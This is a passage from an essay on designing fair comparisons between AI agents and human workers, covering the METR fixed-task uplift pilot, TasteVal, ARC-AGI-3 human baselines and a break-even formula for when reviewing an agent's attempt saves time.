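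A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. In this design, participants can't hold back their favourite tasks, but they also lose the advantage of working on their own code. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures only how much a better model helps someone with an assigned problem.

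### Experts away from their usual work

Some tests compare AI with skilled people working on unfamiliar problems. *TasteVal* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight set AI research problems that required choosing which experiments to run. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

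Taking the best expert attempt sets a high standard of skill, but the experts were working on someone else's problem. In their own projects, researchers know which ideas have already failed and which odd results come from faulty data. The *TasteVal* problems also give quick, easily checked feedback, unlike much real research. The result therefore suggests that a model can outperform good researchers on a well-defined problem that is new to them, but it does not show that the model could take over a project from the researcher running it. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, which was closer to that situation, the original researchers rejected the agents' work.

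### Games that are new to everyone

ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this imbalance because both people and models are new to each game. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each person tried about nine games and earned $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up makes that baseline harder to beat.

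GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own memory features, took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer across all levels. The memory features arguably make the comparison fairer, since a person also remembers earlier moves. In a different test, Astra could write and run programs to plan its moves. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its software.

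Familiarity was still not perfectly equal. OpenAI could study the 25 public games before Astra played the unpublished ones, while most human players could learn only from the few games they had played earlier in the session. But neither side knew the rules of an unpublished game before playing it, so this tests learning something new much better than a contest in one side's workplace does.

### Choosing the right people for the question

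A company that wants to replace a newcomer on a one-off job should compare the agent with a skilled contractor, and count the time the contractor spends learning the codebase. METR's original time horizons come close to this comparison. For a permanent job, the company should compare the agent with an employee who has worked there for several months, because new employees become familiar with the code over that time and an agent that starts every session without notes does not.

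For assisting an expert, the fair comparison is the same expert with and without the agent, on the expert's own work. A simple calculation shows why results for newcomers carry over so badly. Suppose someone needs time t to fix an issue and time r to review an agent's attempt, and will do the work by hand if the attempt fails. Asking the agent saves time only if its success rate p satisfies

r + (1 − p)t < t, or p > r/t

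Kwa and colleagues measured average review times of 3.5 minutes for maintainers and 8 minutes for contractors. These times give very different thresholds for the crashing plot in the table.

| Person | Fixing it alone | Reviewing one attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 5 min | 3.5 min | 70% |
| Contractor | 81 min | 8 min | 10% |

An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would save the contractor time but slow the maintainer down. The calculation leaves out the agent's price and the time needed to write the request. It also assumes that both can tell a good fix from a bad one, though the contractors' scores were much less consistent than the maintainers'.

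A test of general ability should compare agents and people who are new to the problem and have comparable tools, as in ARC-AGI-3's main comparison. Such a test measures how efficiently an agent learns, but it cannot predict whether the agent will outperform a person with five years' experience in the job.
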